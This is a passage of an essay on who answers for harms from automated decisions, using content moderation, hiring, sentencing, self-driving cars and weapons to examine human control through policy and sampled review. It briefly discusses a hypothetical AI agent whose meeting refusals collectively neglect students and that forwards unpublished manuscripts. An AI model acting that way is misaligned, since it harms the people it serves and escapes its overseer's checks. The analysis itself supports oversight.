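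The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. If the group leader could not have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier one, when she wrote the agent's instructions and could take precautions. They conclude that she owes the students an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. She would not deserve blame if she could justify the refusals, or if she admitted that her instructions were inadequate but showed that she could not reasonably have known.

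That account convincingly explains who should answer for unforeseen harm, but it does not show that she directed the harm. A dog's owner may have to answer for a bite she did not order. The objection therefore succeeds for patterns that nobody foresaw, at least until the people in charge learn of them. If they then keep the rule, they are choosing its known effects. Meta began to reconsider its "shaheed" policy in 2020 and kept it until 2024, so by the end it could no longer describe the resulting removals as accidental.

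A manager who declines to measure mistakes in one language can still foresee that some will continue, even if she doesn't know what they are, so companies can't escape this conclusion by not looking. Baum and colleagues make inspection part of control for a similar reason. The group leader will not have thought of everything in advance, so she has to review the agent's behavior over many actions and revise its instructions.

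Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they leave institutions for later work. In a large company, the people who know about a problem may not be the people who can fix it. Meta's reviewers, for example, kept restoring the Colombian cartoon, but it stayed in the bank. The company had both the knowledge and the power to fix the mistake, but apparently no single person did, as with the programmers and commanders in the weapons example.

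Several parties can also be answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that one party's responsibility need not reduce another's. A platform could be fully answerable for choosing another company's language model, and the supplier fully answerable for a model that ignores the platform's policy.

Critics warn that written instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control. People can also use automation to obscure their own responsibility for its results, which *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) calls "agency laundering". Wagner points out that a human reviewer can serve the same purpose. If a company attributes a decision to an employee who had a few seconds to approve it, attention may shift away from the people who set the threshold and the employee's workload.

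### Where else the precedent applies

Moderation is unusually well suited to direction through policy because its decisions are numerous and similar, so a sample can show how often they are wrong. If 5% of removals are mistaken, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. An office that makes only 20 decisions a year, with the same error rate, has about a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes that year.

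Experts can also reassess a removed post, and the platform can usually restore it if the removal was a mistake. This makes it less risky to try a new threshold, though a news report may no longer matter by the time it is restored. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), it is unclear whether reviewing automated removals afterwards is enough to correct errors or prevent the harm they cause.

Sorting email closely resembles content moderation. An AI agent that ranks incoming messages makes many similar decisions, and its owner sets the standard, can check a sample and can usually move a misplaced message back. But Baum and colleagues' imaginary agent also forwards unpublished manuscripts, and nobody can make the recipients forget what they have read. Its decisions about meetings are hard to check by sampling. Each refusal could have a good reason, so a random sample would contain no mistakes,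 even if the week's refusals together neglected the students. The group leader would have to compare how the agent treated different groups, as Meta has to do with languages. She could also instruct the agent to stop and ask her in specified situations.

Automated hiring resembles moderation but is harder to check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a system that learns from current employees' interviews and performance reviews, then scores candidates' video interviews. The employer sets a passing score, much as a platform sets a threshold. Experts could review a sample of rejected interviews, but that would show only whether they agreed with the software, because the employer never learns how well the rejected candidates would have done the job. Criminal sentencing has the same problem. If a judge jails someone with a high risk score, nobody can find out whether that person would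 have reoffended if released. Someone wrongly jailed also cannot get that time back, even if the mistake is later corrected.

Wagner compares Facebook's moderation with border searches based on passenger records. Software estimates how likely a traveller is to belong to a group of criminals, and police officers choose the probability above which they will search someone. A search usually shows whether the suspicion was correct, so the police can estimate their precision. But to estimate how many criminals they miss, they would have to search a random sample of people the software did not flag, and an unjustified search is an intrusion they cannot undo. A platform, by contrast, can review a random sample of the posts it left up without disturbing anybody.

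Wagner's other comparison is with self-driving cars. Drivers take about 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is often too slow to correct an individual decision. As in moderation, control therefore depends largely on what people decide in advance. But YouTube could accept more wrongful removals for three months to see how a new setting worked, whereas a car company cannot accept more crashes for that purpose, so it needs much stronger evidence before it puts software on the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest another form of advance control, giving automated cars separate lanes where they will not meet cyclists or pedestrians.

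The precedent is weakest for weapons, because people cannot reverse a mistaken attack and may be unable to establish afterwards who the victims were. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, discuss human control over individual attacks as a requirement of international law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whether highly autonomous weapons could one day meet their conditions without a separate human decision on each attack. But success at moderating posts would be poor evidence that an army's weapons met those conditions, since platforms learned much of what they know by making mistakes and correcting them.

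Moderation also differs from most public decisions in who sets the standard. A removal counts as correct if it follows the platform's own rules, which the platform can change, as Meta did in January 2025. A benefits agency can recheck a sample of its decisions, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did, but it applies a law it did not write and cannot make a wrongful refusal correct by redefining disability. The agency's staff can set policy on how to decide claims, but a claimant can ask a court whether that policy is lawful.
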